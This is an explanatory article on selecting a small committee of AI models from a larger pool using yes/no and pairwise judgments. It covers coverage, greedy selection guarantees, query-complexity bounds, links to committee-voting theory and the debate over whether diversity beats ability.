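# Choosing an ensemble of AI models from yes/no and pairwise feedback

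## The selection problem and the two kinds of feedback

Ensemble selection means choosing, from a large pool of AI models, a small set that together does some body of work well. Organisations face this problem because one language model becomes many different systems under different instructions, and no single system is best at everything. Running the whole pool on every job would cost too much, but choosing a good set requires evidence about how the systems perform. Collecting that evidence also costs money, since a person or a program must judge each output. In *Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback*, Neoh, Teh and colleagues (2026) ask how many judgments a good choice requires when each judgment is simply a yes or no about one output or a preference between two.

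Suppose an insurer wants to use language models to summarize claims. It has five models and has written eight prompts for each, which makes forty combinations, but it only has the budget to run three of them on each new claim. There are 9,880 ways to pick three from forty. Only claims handlers can tell a sound summary from a bad one, and they have other work to do. Reading all forty outputs for each of 1,000 past claims, at two minutes an output, would take them more than 1,300 hours. The insurer could rank the combinations individually and keep the top three, but these might well be three prompts for the same model that all fail on the same claims.

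Each of the forty combinations is a *candidate*, and m is the number of candidates. A candidate can include more than the model itself. For one experiment, Neoh and colleagues gave five language models twenty system prompts each and dropped eleven combinations that ran too slowly, which left 89 candidates. For programming work, the natural candidate is a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model open files, edit code and run tests.

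A *task* is one piece of work, here one claim. The *task distribution* is the population of tasks that the chosen models will face, with each kind of task as frequent as it is in practice. The insurer sees only a sample of this population, and what it learns about its candidates applies to future claims only to the extent that the sample resembles them. For example, results on last winter's storm damage claims may be poor predictors of how well a model will handle car theft claims in the summer.

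The *committee* is the set of models the insurer chooses, and k is its size, in this case three. The limit k reflects the cost of running the committee, since every extra member means more model calls and more outputs to check. This is separate from the cost of choosing the committee. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) makes the same distinction for teams that buy coding agents, with one budget for trial runs of the candidates and another for the chosen agent's work on future jobs.

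### Two questions a judge can answer

A *binary query* is a yes/no question about whether one candidate succeeds on one task. A claims handler answers one by checking whether the payout figure in a summary matches the policy, and a program answers one by running a test on a piece of code. The answer can also depend on professional judgment. In *Precision Proactivity* (2025), a study of AI-assisted financial valuation, experienced valuers graded work on several five-point scales and also answered one yes/no question about whether the work would be satisfactory in a work context.

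A *pairwise query* is a question about which of two candidates did better on one task. A manager answers one when she reads two draft letters to the same claimant and picks the one she would rather send. Answering can take a long time. In *GDPval* (2025), which tests models on realistic professional work, experts from the relevant occupation spent over an hour on average on each comparison of unlabelled pieces of work.

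Yes/no answers and comparisons have advantages over a score out of ten, even though a score seems to contain more information. For many tasks a yes/no question is the natural one, such as whether code passes its tests. Comparisons help because people are bad at scoring. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a rater who may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but is still confident about which of two answers is more accurate. Scores also depend on who gives them, since one reviewer may give a seven to an answer that another would give a five.

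*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) tested this in seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Five of the tasks had correct answers, such as judging the areas of circles or the distances between cities, and the other two asked for opinions, such as ratings of advertising taglines. Some workers gave numbers, while others said only which of two items had the larger number. The researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both groups' errors in the same way. Direct comparisons had less error in all seven experiments, which suggests that people do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. For distances between cities, the error was 17%, against 46% for comparisons derived from numbers, and the median worker finished in 84 seconds instead of 305.

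Professionals show a similar pattern. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal documents produced at three levels of quality. Lawyers who compared two documents preferred the one from the higher level 67% of the time. When lawyers scored documents against a detailed list of criteria, the higher-level document scored better only 54% of the time, with ties counting half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a scoring. But the better documents were also longer, and a follow-up that reversed the lengths suggested that length accounted for about two thirds of the lawyers' above-chance preference for them. Comparisons may therefore have been faster and seemed more accurate partly because lawyers assumed that longer documents were better, an assumption that would serve an insurer badly.

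Comparisons are often cheaper to collect and less noisy than scores, but each one gives only a single bit of information. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend comparisons only where their noise is low enough to make up for this, and suggest first trying both methods on a few items with known answers.

### What each answer leaves out

A yes doesn't measure how good an output is. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian participants to mark each of three AI answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging every prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three answers won a majority. The majority verdicts on those prompts show that more than one answer was good enough, but not which was best. Not knowing which is best doesn't matter for the insurer's payout figures, but it might be a serious loss for letters to bereaved claimants.

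A preference has the opposite gap, since it ranks two outputs without showing whether either is any good. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), on judging computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor method that wins nearly every comparison because the other method is very poor. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found this problem in systems that generate several answers and keep the one a preference-trained scorer rates highest. As the number of answers rose from 1 to 32, the cases in which the system accepted an unacceptable answer more than doubled.

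Rho and Lee's remedy is to let judges reject every option. Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of human preferences between AI answers, could similarly choose "Neither response is valid" when a pair was too bad to be worth ranking. The pairwise query of Neoh and colleagues has no such option and no way to record indecision. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) points out that a forced choice is recorded the same way whether the judge was certain or torn.

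A committee can therefore win its comparisons by a wide margin even when no candidate's output is fit to send. An insurer that cares about both the standard and the ranking has to ask both the yes/no question and the pairwise one, or use some ratings to fix the scale. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used ratings this way with fifteen experts on Chinese painting. The experts agreed with one another more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the researchers took the order from the comparisons and used the ratings on which experts agreed to assign values to the positions in that order.

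### The rules of the model

Neoh and colleagues turn the insurer's predicament into a mathematical problem by fixing a few rules, and their guarantees hold only under these rules.

The committee's value on a task is the value of its best member. With binary feedback, the committee succeeds if at least one of its three members succeeds. With pairwise feedback, it ranks as high as its highest-ranked member. This measure suits a writer who reads three drafts and uses one. It also relies on the substantial assumption that someone or something can recognise the best output.

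Tasks can be reused. The insurer can draw a past claim at random, store it, and return to it later to ask about another candidate. It can also use earlier answers to decide what to ask next. For example, if the first candidate it chooses fails on 200 of the stored claims, it can try the other candidates on just those 200, which would be impossible if each claim could be used only once.

Answers are assumed to be fixed and free of error. For every task, each candidate either succeeds or fails, or, in the pairwise case, there is one strict ranking of all m candidates from best to worst. Asking the same question twice therefore adds no information. The ranking has no ties, and it has no cycles within a task, so if draft A beats draft B and B beats C, then A beats C. Different tasks can have entirely different rankings. An insurer can come close to having fixed answers by running each candidate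 once per stored claim and keeping the output, so that the model's randomness doesn't change the results partway through. Human judges are harder to keep consistent, and they make mistakes.

Finally, the only resource the model counts is queries made before deployment. The number of these queries is a selection method's *query complexity*. The model assumes no further human labelling after deployment. It also counts every query equally, whether it takes a clerk ten seconds or an expert an hour. This simplification means that a method that concentrates its queries on hard tasks can cost more than its query count suggests. In the records that Srinivasan and Menzies studied, an attempt at one of the hardest software repairs cost $4.38 on average, against $2.59 for repairs of middling difficulty.

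### How close, and how sure

No finite sample of claims can guarantee that the insurer finds the best committee, because two candidates may be almost equally good and the sample may happen to favor the worse one. The guarantees therefore come with two numbers. The first, ε (epsilon), is the error that the insurer will tolerate. With ε = 0.05, an estimated success rate may be off by up to five percentage points. The second, δ (delta), is the chance the insurer accepts that an unrepresentative sample will push the error beyond ε. With δ = 0.05, a method that is "within ε with probability at least 1 − δ" stays within its stated error at least 95 times in 100.

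How many tasks does this take? Start with one candidate whose true success rate is p. The insurer checks it on T random tasks and uses the share of successes as its estimate. The typical error of such an estimate is √(p(1−p)/T), which is never more than 1/(2√T). Because T sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent samples, makes this exact. The probability that the estimate misses p by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Tε²), and setting this equal to δ gives

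T ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

| Tolerated error ε | Tasks for 95% confidence | Tasks for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 185 | 265 |
| 5 points | 738 | 1,060 |
| 1 point | 18,445 | 26,492 |

The number of samples needed to estimate a rate depends much more on the margin of error than on the confidence level. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the number by less than half, while narrowing the margin from five percentage points to one multiplies it by 25. As a rule of thumb, estimating a rate to within ε therefore takes about 1/ε² samples.

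In general, a cleverer way of asking cannot avoid the need for on the order of 1/ε² answers. Suppose one candidate succeeds half the time and another succeeds slightly more often, by a margin proportional to ε. Each answer gives only order ε² of evidence about which candidate is which, so telling them apart reliably takes on the order of 1/ε² answers. Neoh and colleagues build their lower bounds on this fact.

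The 1/ε² rule can make real comparisons expensive. Srinivasan and Menzies examined 34 runs of coding agents on 48 software repairs, which cost about $5,400 in total. The most accurate run cost $170.78. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 percentage points lower, but 48 tasks are too few to establish that the more expensive agent is really better. On 48 tasks, a standard test cannot confirm a gap smaller than 12.5 points, even if one agent wins every repair on which the two differ. With the disagreements that actually occur, the true gap would have to be 20.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. By the 1/ε² rule, reducing that gap to about five points would take sixteen times as many tasks, and would cost about $86,000 if all 34 runs attempted every task.

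### Where the problem comes from

The idea of choosing a problem-solving method by looking at the problem is older than language models. Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975), a Purdue University technical report that became a journal article the next year, gave the question its standard form: given a set of algorithms and a particular instance of a problem, which algorithm will do best on it? Researchers later used the same reasoning to assemble portfolios of algorithms. In their survey *Automated algorithm selection*, Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues (2019) observe that hard computational problems usually have no single best algorithm, only a set of algorithms with complementary strengths. Most of this work tries to predict the right algorithm for each instance from the instance's features. Neoh and colleagues have the more modest goal of finding a small fixed set whose members together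 cover the instances.

In 2004, Caruana, Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues trained libraries of thousands of models and built ensembles from them by repeatedly adding whichever model most improved the ensemble's performance (*Ensemble Selection from Libraries of Models*). The procedure is still in use, and AutoML's *Weighted ensemble caruana* documents a current implementation. It requires every model's prediction on every validation example, along with the correct answers. The insurer has to pay for each of these, so it wants to use as few as possible.

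The mathematics comes from the theory of elections. When voters elect a committee of k members, one way to judge the committee is by how well each voter's favourite member represents that voter. Neoh and colleagues treat tasks as the voters. A task "approves" every candidate that succeeds on it, as on an approval ballot, where a voter may tick any number of names. In the pairwise case, the task ranks the candidates, as on a preferential ballot. Most earlier work on committee elections starts from a fixed list of voters. Here there may be infinitely many tasks, the insurer sees only a random sample of them, and it must collect each task's ballot one yes/no answer or comparison at a time.

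## Coverage, or how often at least one chosen model succeeds

With yes/no feedback, the measure of a committee S is its *coverage*, the probability that at least one member succeeds on a random task. Neoh and colleagues write this as v(S). The *miss rate*, 1 − v(S), is the probability that every member fails.

Suppose there are ten tasks, all equally common, and four candidates:

| Candidate | Tasks it solves | Accuracy |
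|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 to 5 | 50% |
| D | 4 to 7 | 40% |
| C | 7 to 9 | 30% |

An organisation that can choose only two candidates and selects them by accuracy will take A and B. But B solves only tasks that A also solves, so the pair covers the same six tasks as A alone. A and C cover nine, the most any committee can cover, because all four candidates fail on task 10. The best pair therefore includes the candidate with the lowest accuracy. C and D, the two least accurate candidates, cover six tasks, as many as A and B.

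The trouble with a leaderboard is that coverage depends on a number that it leaves out. For two candidates,

v({A, B}) = (A's accuracy) + (B's accuracy) − (share of tasks that both solve).

Two candidates with accuracies of 60% and 50% can have any coverage from 60% to 100%. If their successes were independent, coverage would be 80%. A and B overlap as much as possible, so their coverage is 60%. A and C never succeed on the same task, so their coverage is 90%, compared with 72% if their successes were independent. *Complementarity* is the degree to which candidates succeed on different tasks, and it can range from none to a great deal while their accuracies stay the same.

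Once A is on the committee, tasks 7 to 10 remain unsolved. C solves three of these four, so its *rescue rate* is 75%. D's is 25% and B's is zero. A candidate's *marginal gain*, the amount it adds to coverage, is the miss rate times its rescue rate, which for C is 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The miss rate is the same for every candidate, so the best addition is always the one that solves the most missed tasks.

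Coverage also determines the score when two committees are compared task by task. A committee earns one point when only it succeeds, and half a point when both succeed or both fail. Neoh and colleagues show that S then averages ½ + ½(v(S) − v(S′)) against S′, where v is coverage. For example, the committee of A and C scores 0.65 against the committee of A and B. A committee with the highest possible coverage for its size therefore never scores below one half against another of that size.

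### The same problem in elections and in computer science

Chamberlin and Courant (1983), in *Representative Deliberations and Representative Decisions*, studied a rule for electing a committee that represents voters proportionally. In its approval version, a voter is represented if at least one candidate they approve of wins a seat, and the rule elects the committee that represents the most voters. If tasks are the voters and models are the candidates, this committee is the set of models with the highest coverage.

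Taking the top k models on a leaderboard corresponds to a different voting rule, multiwinner approval voting, which elects the k candidates with the most approvals. A voter counts once for every approved winner. A and B have eleven approvals between them, while A and C have nine, so A and B win. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* (2022) places both rules in one family, whose members give different weights to a voter's second, third and later approved winners. The weights are 1, 0, 0 and so on for coverage, 1, 1, 1 for multiwinner approval voting, and 1, ½, ⅓ for proportional approval voting. Under proportional approval voting, A and B score 8.5, and A and C score 9. An insurer whose staff sometimes overlook a correct summary might well prefer a rule that, unlike coverage, gives a second success some weight.

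Computer scientists call this problem *maximum coverage*: given a collection of sets, choose k whose union contains as many elements as possible. Here each set contains the tasks that one candidate solves. If the insurer already knew which tasks each candidate solves, a computer could quickly check all 9,880 trios from its forty candidates. The experiment by Neoh and colleagues has 89 candidates, which would require checking about five trillion committees of ten. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast method that always found the best committee would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

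### Diminishing returns

The obvious shortcut is *greedy selection*, which builds the committee one member at a time, always adding the candidate that increases coverage most. In the ten-task example, it finds the best pair by choosing A, which solves six tasks, and then C, which solves three more. It generally works reasonably well because coverage is *submodular*, meaning that a new member adds no more to a committee than to any smaller committee inside it.

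To prove this, take a committee S, a larger committee T that contains all of S, a candidate c outside T, and a single task.

- If T already covers the task, c adds nothing to T. It may or may not add something to S, but it cannot take anything away.
- If T does not cover the task, then neither does S, because every member of S is also in T. If c solves the task, it adds the task to both committees. If c fails, it adds the task to neither.

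In both cases c adds at least as much to S as to T. This holds for every task, so it also holds for coverage, which is the average over tasks. For example, candidate D adds four tasks to an empty committee, one to a committee of A alone, and none to a committee of A and C.

The proof puts no conditions on the candidates. They can be strong or weak, and near copies of one another or completely different.

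### What greedy selection guarantees

Greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%, with e ≈ 2.718) of the best coverage possible for a committee of the same size. This result, from 1978, holds for every submodular value that starts at zero and never falls when a member joins. *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (Feige, 1998) includes a proof of a few lines for maximum coverage. OPT denotes the coverage of the best committee of size k, and S denotes the members that greedy selection has chosen so far.

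1. The best committee covers a share OPT of all tasks and S covers v(S). The tasks that the best committee covers and S misses therefore make up at least OPT − v(S), the current gap.
2. The k members of the best committee cover all those missed tasks between them, so at least one member must cover 1/k of them or more. Adding that member to S would gain at least (OPT − v(S))/k.
3. Greedy selection adds the candidate with the largest gain, so it gains at least this much. After the step, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k) times its earlier size.
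4. The gap starts at OPT, when the committee is empty. After k steps it is at most (1 − 1/k)^k × OPT, which is less than OPT/e for every k. Coverage is therefore at least (1 − 1/e) × OPT.

Diminishing returns matter in step 2. Without them, two candidates could achieve together what neither achieves even in part alone. There might then be no single candidate worth adding, and greedy selection would have no basis for choosing one.

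Small committees have a better guarantee than 63%, since (1 − 1/k)^k is further below 1/e when k is small. The same calculation also shows what happens if greedy selection continues past k members, while the comparison is still with the best committee of k:

| Size k of the best committee | Share of its coverage guaranteed with k greedy choices | With 2k greedy choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 93.8% |
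| 3 | 70.4% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 67.2% | 89.3% |
| 10 | 65.1% | 87.8% |
| Very large | 63.2% | 86.5% |

These are shares of the best coverage, not of all tasks. If the best three models in the insurer's pool cover half the claims, three greedy choices are guaranteed to cover at least about 35% of claims.

Greedy selection can miss the best committee. Suppose model P solves tasks 1 to 3, Q solves 4 to 6, and R solves 2 to 5. With k = 2, greedy selection takes R first because it solves the most tasks. Adding either P or Q then gains only one more task, so the committee covers five of the six. P and Q together cover all six, so the best committee leaves out R, the most accurate model.

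Five out of six is 83%, above the 75% minimum in the table, but a small change to the example lowers the result to exactly 75%. Suppose P solves tasks 1 to 4, Q solves 5 to 8, and R solves 3 to 6. Each solves four tasks, so the first choice is a tie. If R is chosen, the second member adds only two tasks, and the committee covers six out of eight.

One remedy is to try several starting points. *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function* (Nemhauser and Wolsey, 1978) analyses methods that try every starting set of q members and complete each one greedily. For a committee of three, setting q = 1 raises the guarantee from 70% to 83%. The insurer would run greedy selection once from each of the forty candidates and keep the best result. If it already has every candidate's answers on the stored claims, this takes a little computing time and no further judgments.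 In the example with P, Q and R, greedy selection picks Q next when it starts from P.

Feige proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can give a guarantee above 63% that holds for all committee sizes. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P = NP would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists think is false.

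Feige's proof turns logical formulas into coverage problems. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, k sets can cover every element. If every assignment leaves a certain fraction of its clauses unsatisfied, k sets can cover hardly more than 63%. An algorithm that always reached 70% of the best coverage could tell these two kinds of formula apart, which is NP-hard. Feige divides the elements into k equal parts in many different ways. The k parts of a single division cover everything, but parts from different divisions overlap, and each new one covers only 1/k of the elements still uncovered. The greedy proof uses the same fraction, so it also arrives at 63%.

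This limit applies when k is part of the problem and can grow. It matters less to an insurer that wants three models, because the insurer can check every trio. *Near-Tight Algorithms for the Chamberlin-Courant and Thiele Voting Rules* shows that the limit remains even if the running time can grow arbitrarily fast with k, as long as it grows only polynomially in everything else. That result assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

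Real pools can also be easier than the worst case. *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) gives a better guarantee for greedy selection when every task has at least p candidates that solve it. If pk/m is greater than 1, the guaranteed share is 1 − e^(−pk/m). With forty candidates, three places and at least twenty candidates that succeed on each claim, the guarantee is 78%. Choosing well matters least in such pools, though, because even a random trio would cover most claims.

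A different guarantee may be more useful to someone who has to defend the choice. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) relates coverage to *justified representation*, a fairness condition from voting theory. In the version that applies here, if more than 1/(k + 1) of the voters all approve one candidate, the committee must include a candidate that at least one of those voters approves. Committees with the highest coverage satisfy this condition, and so do greedy ones. For the insurer's three places, this means that no candidate left out could add more than a quarter of all claims to the committee's coverage. If one could add that much to a greedy committee, then by diminishing returns it would have added at least as much at each of the three earlier steps, so each greedy choice must also have added more than a quarter. The committee would then cover more than three quarters of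 the claims, leaving less than a quarter to add.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Neoh and colleagues connect their complementary committees to a well-known idea about human teams, that a diverse team can beat a team of stronger individuals. Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) did much to popularize the idea. It reported that a randomly selected team did better than a team of the best individual performers, because the best performers tend to be alike. People have since used the result to argue for diversity in science, universities and, in a brief to the US Supreme Court, the armed forces.

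The evidence was a computer simulation, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* using a circle of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each problem solver had three different step sizes between 1 and 12. It tried them in turn, moved whenever a step led somewhere higher, and stopped when none did. In a team of nine, each member started where the previous one had stopped, and the team finished when nobody could improve. Over 1,000 random landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, against 92.53 for teams of the nine best individuals, and the random team did better 97.6% of the time. The best individuals had a lot in common. On one landscape, for example, all nine used the steps 4 and 12.

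The simulation result is real, but Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, showed that the theorem Hong and Page offered to explain it was false as stated and, once corrected, close to trivial. The corrected version depends on drawing solvers repeatedly from a small pool, with unlimited copies of each. If the pool has six distinct solvers, fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty of 10,000 draws will almost certainly all be copies of the single best solver. The theorem assumes that all six together always succeed and that the best one sometimes fails, however many times it is copied. The random group's win follows from these assumptions, so it shows little about diversity.

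Thompson's counterexample to the original theorem is more instructive for choosing models. It has four starting points and three solvers. The best solver reaches the top from two of the points. The other two solvers behave differently from the best one and from each other, but they reach the top only from a point where the best solver also does. Their rescue rate is therefore zero, and all three solvers together do no better than the best one alone.

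Thompson also argued that the random teams in the simulation won because they were random. Hong and Page had measured diversity by comparing two lists of steps position by position. When Thompson built teams with the maximum diversity on this measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. But this measure counts the lists (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built teams with as many different step sizes as possible across their members, and these clearly beat the random teams, which is good evidence against Thompson's explanation. Singer's *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* also defends diversity as the explanation and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure it. Kuehn's *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* rejects most of Thompson's criticism but still finds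 value in the discussion of randomness.

Even with a sensible measure of diversity, the slogan is not true in general. On Hong and Page's landscapes, neighboring heights are unrelated, so a solver that does well on one landscape has no advantage on the next, and its high rank is mostly luck. Grim and colleagues made the landscapes smoother, which let skill carry over from one to another. Beyond a modest degree of smoothness, a team of the nine best solvers beat the random team. The margin was small (0.760 against 0.756 in one setting), and it disappeared when solvers could use a wider range of steps. Letting all members search at once, instead of in turn, also favored the random teams.

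Other critics go further, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) reaches the opposite conclusion, that ability beats diversity, after changing the theorem's assumptions to make what it considers a fair comparison. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that such models of group problem solving give no reliable evidence of when. That last conclusion seems right, and it is a good reason not to base any case for mixed committees of AI models on Hong and Page.

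A new member raises coverage by exactly the share of tasks that it solves and the committee misses. This follows from the definition of coverage and doesn't depend on their result. Other differences, such as a different developer, prompt or writing style, help only if they lead to successes on missed tasks. A candidate that solved only task 1 of the ten would be very unlike A but would add no coverage, because A already solves that task.

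The ten-task example reproduces Hong and Page's finding. A pair drawn at random from the four candidates covers 7.2 tasks on average, while the two most accurate cover six. If B solved tasks 6 to 10 instead of 1 to 5, the two most accurate would cover all ten, and a random pair would cover 7.3 on average. Each candidate's accuracy, and therefore the leaderboard, is the same in both cases, so an organisation can only tell which case it is in by checking which tasks each candidate solves.

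## How many right-or-wrong judgments are needed

In the simplest method, the insurer draws T past claims at random, has handlers judge all m candidates on each one, calculates the share of claims each possible committee covers, and picks the committee with the highest share. This takes exactly mT binary queries, so the number of queries depends on how large T has to be.

For a single committee fixed in advance, 738 claims are enough for an error of five points at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. Choosing among thousands of committees takes more claims, because some committees will look better on the sample than they are, and the winner may be one of these. Neoh and colleagues allow for this in three steps.

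1. They require every committee's estimate to be within ε/2 of its true coverage. At worst, the sample then flatters the chosen committee by ε/2 and undersells the best one by ε/2, so the chosen committee is at most ε worse than the best.
2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one particular committee's estimate misses by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−Tε²/2).
3. The chance that at least one of N committees has a bad estimate is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is N times as large. This step is called a *union bound*. Setting the total equal to δ gives

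T ≥ (2/ε²) × (ln N + ln(2/δ)).

With 89 candidates there are 113,564 possible committees of three. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 11,700 tasks and therefore 1.04 million queries. The insurer's pool of forty still requires about 10,300 claims and 412,000 judgments at 95% confidence. One claims handler working full-time would need seven years to make them at two minutes each.

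The number of committees has little effect because it enters only through its logarithm. The pool of 89 contains 45 million times as many committees of ten as committees of three, but T only rises from 11,700 to 25,800. The 1/ε² factor and the multiplication by m add far more to the number of judgments needed.

Running greedy selection on the same table of answers avoids searching through all the committees. It also needs fewer tasks, about 7,800 (694,000 queries) instead of 11,700 for the pool of 89 models, because its guarantee is weaker. It guarantees 63% of the best coverage, minus ε, so an error in estimating the best committee's coverage counts for only 63% as much.

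### One slightly better coin

Asking the questions in a better order can sometimes avoid most of these judgments, but Neoh and colleagues prove that no method can always do so, even when choosing only one candidate.

Suppose that each of m candidates succeeds on a task with the probability that its own coin lands heads. All the coins are fair except one, which lands heads with probability ½ + 2ε. Every other candidate is 2ε worse, so a method must find the biased coin to come within ε of the best. Tossing one coin gives no information about the others, so the method needs the usual 1/ε² or so tosses for nearly every coin, which is on the order of m/ε² in total.

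The proof compares this situation with one in which all m coins are fair. A method must still name a candidate when all the coins are fair, and it can name at most one candidate more than half the time. If any other candidate's coin were the biased one, the method would have to name that candidate at least two thirds of the time, as the theorem requires. Only answers about that candidate can raise the probability from one half to two thirds, and this takes at least 1/(192ε²) such answers on average. The same argument applies to m − 1 candidates, so the total number of answers needed is at least (m − 1)/(192ε²).

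This lower bound depends on m and ε in the same way as the number of queries in full questioning, but the two numbers are far apart. For 89 candidates and ε = 0.05, the bound is 183 queries, or about two per candidate, and two tosses per coin are too few to reliably find a 60% coin among 88 fair ones. The true requirement must be much higher than 183, but the proof doesn't show how much higher. The proof also covers only the choice of a single candidate, so it leaves open whether larger committees need the extra factor ln N, which grows roughly in proportion to k.

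### Asking only about missed tasks

A real pool usually contains some plainly weak candidates, rather than 88 identical ones and one that is slightly better, and the committee already solves many of the tasks after one or two choices. *Failure-conditioned greedy selection*, the main method that Neoh and colleagues propose for binary feedback, uses both facts.

A candidate's marginal gain is the committee's miss rate times the candidate's rescue rate. The miss rate is the same for every candidate, so finding the largest gain only requires comparing rescue rates, which depend only on tasks that the committee misses. If the committee already handles a claim correctly, there is no need to judge the other candidates' summaries of it.

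Suppose the committee misses 30% of tasks, and two candidates would add 15 and 6 percentage points of coverage. The gap between them is 0.09 over all tasks. Their rescue rates on the missed tasks are 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 and 0.06/0.3 = 0.2, so the gap there is 0.3. The number of samples needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so sampling only missed tasks reduces that number by a factor of (0.3/0.09)², or about eleven.

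Part of this elevenfold saving comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which treats every yes/no average as if it were as noisy as a fair coin, although gains of 15% and 6% are less noisy. With an inequality that accounts for the actual noise, such as Bernstein's, the saving is a little over threefold. We would expect a saving of about that size, since the method now skips the 70% of tasks that carried no information about which model to add.

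The comparison uses an elimination routine that starts with the current committee, the possible additions, a tolerated error η (eta) in the rescue rate, and a tolerated chance of failure δ.

1. Put every candidate on an active list.
2. Draw random tasks and test the committee on each, until it fails on one.
3. Ask whether each active candidate succeeds on that missed task, and update the share of missed tasks that each has solved so far.
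4. Calculate the margin of error. After r missed tasks it is √(ln(4ar²/δ)/(2r)), where a is the number of candidates on the list at the start.
5. Find the highest share on the active list.
6. Remove any candidate whose share plus the margin is less than the highest share minus the margin and minus η.
7. Stop if only one candidate is left or the margin is at most η/4, and choose the active candidate with the highest share. Otherwise go back to step 2.

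The terms a and r² in step 4 widen the margin because the routine checks the results after every task. Someone who checks that frequently with an ordinary margin of error, and stops at the first striking difference, will often mistake chance variation for a real difference. With the wider margin, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that every candidate's share stays within the margin of its true rescue rate in every round.

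As long as that holds, the routine can't remove the best candidate. The best candidate's share plus the margin is at least its true rate. The leader's share minus the margin is at most the leader's true rate, which is no higher than the best candidate's. The best candidate therefore never meets the condition in step 6, and the candidate the routine chooses has a rescue rate within η of the best.

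Weak candidates drop out early, and the remaining questions go to the candidates still on the list. In the pool of 89, with two members already chosen and a miss rate of 30%, a candidate whose rescue rate is 0.3 below the leader's typically drops out after about 750 missed tasks, and one further behind drops out sooner.

To build a committee, the method starts with no members and runs the routine once for each of the k places. It sets η so that each choice adds at most ε/k less coverage than the best available addition would. In the greedy proof, these k losses total at most ε, so the final coverage is at least 63% of the best possible, minus ε. If the miss rate falls to ε/k or below, another model can add at most ε/k of coverage, so the method fills the remaining places arbitrarily.

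The insurer needs the miss rate to set η but doesn't know it, so Neoh and colleagues give a version that estimates it. For three members, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, this version tests the current committee on random tasks until it has failed 29 times. If 3,480 tasks produce fewer than 29 failures, the miss rate is very probably below ε/k and the method stops. Otherwise, the method uses the number of tasks tested to calculate an upper estimate of the miss rate that is at most four times too high, and the elimination routine starts with the 29 missed tasks.

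### When the saving disappears

Up to a logarithmic factor, the number of questions about one candidate in one step is at most of order

(miss rate)² / max(gap, ε/k)²,

where the gap is the difference between the best marginal gain and this candidate's. The total adds this up over all remaining candidates and all k steps. For a fixed gap, a committee that misses 30% of tasks makes the next comparison 11 times cheaper than an empty committee does, and one that misses 10% makes it 100 times cheaper. The ε/k in the denominator limits the cost of near ties, since the method doesn't need to separate candidates that are almost equally good.

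This bound counts only the questions about new candidates. The method also has to find tasks the committee misses, by testing it on an average of 1/(miss rate) random tasks per failure. Suppose a committee of two misses 30% of tasks and its first member solves 60%. A test takes one query when the first member succeeds and two when it fails, or 1.4 on average. Finding each failure therefore takes about 3.3 tasks and 4.7 queries on average. This adds little when 87 candidates are still active, but it is more than the number of queries needed to test the last two or three. Testing the most accurate committee member first minimizes the queries spent finding failures.

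When the method chooses the first member, the committee is empty and misses every task, so the method has to compare all m candidates on the full range of tasks. It can save questions only by eliminating weak candidates quickly. That may be hard when the pool consists of many prompts for a few models, because the candidates can be similarly accurate. In the pool of 89 that Neoh and colleagues built, the five most accurate candidates were all prompts for the same model, and their accuracies on the training questions ranged from 39% to 43%.

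Near ties can require very many queries. For the third choice in the pool of 89, with ε = 0.05 and a miss rate of 30%, the routine cannot remove either of the two leading candidates if their rescue rates are within 5.6 points of each other. It continues until its margin of error is small enough, which takes about 83,000 missed tasks, and finding those requires drawing about 276,000 tasks. Including the tests of the committee, this one choice uses more than half a million queries, while full questioning with greedy selection uses 694,000 for all three choices. Much of the excess comes from cautious constants in the routine, which a practitioner could relax by giving up the formal guarantee.

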